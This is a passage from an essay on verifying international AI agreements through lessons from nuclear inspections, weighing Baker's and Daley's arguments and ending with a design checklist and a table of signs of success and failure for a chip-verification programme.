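The clearest failure was in detecting secret sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency originally concentrated on nuclear facilities that states had declared. No state is known to have tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a facility under those inspections. But Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities that the agency failed to notice. Iraq hid part of its weapons programme in buildings next to the ones that inspectors were visiting, and outsiders discovered it only after the 1991 Gulf War.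 Governments then gave the agency wider powers. An AI agreement could easily repeat the mistake by monitoring declared data centres well while states cheat at undeclared ones.

Baker concludes that two preparations would make most foreseeable problems of AI verification no harder than those nuclear negotiators managed. Researchers need to develop affordable methods that check chips without exposing secrets, and governments need to set up a limited system early, with powers they can extend quickly. The strong nuclear systems all grew from weaker ones. International inspections covered only research reactors at first, and the superpowers inspected each other's medium-range missiles before their long-range ones. Changes that a majority vote could approve came years before those that every state had to ratify.

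By his rough calculation, inspecting large data centres would cost about the same as nuclear inspections or less. This assumes that no one can get around the rules by using consumer chips.

There are reasons for caution. Baker did the research mainly as a contractor for OpenAI, which has an interest in the answer. He studied agreements that governments had concluded, and few states then attempted serious violations, so the verification systems may have a clean record because they were rarely tested. He also notes that governments currently care less about AI risks than about nuclear weapons and may tolerate less disruption. The incremental approach also took the International Atomic Energy Agency more than 30 years.

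Daley objects to Baker's method of treating secrecy, cost and legal barriers separately. Baker shows that negotiators have overcome a similar version of each barrier, but that does not prove they can overcome all three together if solving one makes another worse. Still, the nuclear negotiators faced the same combination and reached agreements with intrusive inspections. Daley has identified a serious risk, but Baker has the better evidence that governments can sometimes reach agreements despite it.

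### A design checklist

A sponsor that wanted to start in 2027 could reasonably ask for the following:

1. Two or three specific claims to verify, with a target for missed violations and false alarms. "These chips ran only inference" is specific enough to test.
2. A civilian agency in charge that can publish, with access to secret expertise in writing. ARPA spent years trying to get data from the Air Force.
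3. Some hardware that the sponsor owns, so that no company can end the work.
4. A separate budget for attackers, who choose their own methods and report to somebody other than the builders.
5. Public recordings, designs and error rates, including failures. The sponsor may delay publishing a new attack, but only until a fixed date.
6. Five-year grants for people, and a separate budget for the pilot data centre.
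7. Work on undeclared data centres from the first year.
8. Foreign participants, including Chinese ones if they will come, who can build their own copies of the equipment.
9. A second group of users, such as cloud customers or cryptographers.

The sponsor should also write down early what would count as failure, and ask people outside the programme to judge it.

| After | Signs of success | Signs of failure |
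|---|---|---|
| One year | Outside teams are using the hardware, and anyone can download recordings from several kinds of chip doing real work | One contractor has most of the money, or companies are blocking publication |
| Three years | Attackers have tested a full rack, error rates are public, and laboratories in several countries agree on blind samples | Devices work only with cooperative hosts or outdated chips, and trained people are leaving |
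| Five years | A working data centre has run the system for months, and a rival government has tested it or changed a negotiating position because of it | Only allies have seen it, or AI developers have moved to work that it cannot measure |

The programme's success should not be judged by whether a treaty is signed, because it could do everything well and still not lead to one. But if attackers can still defeat every device at the three-year test, the sponsor should stop paying for new devices and spend the money on preparing human inspections.
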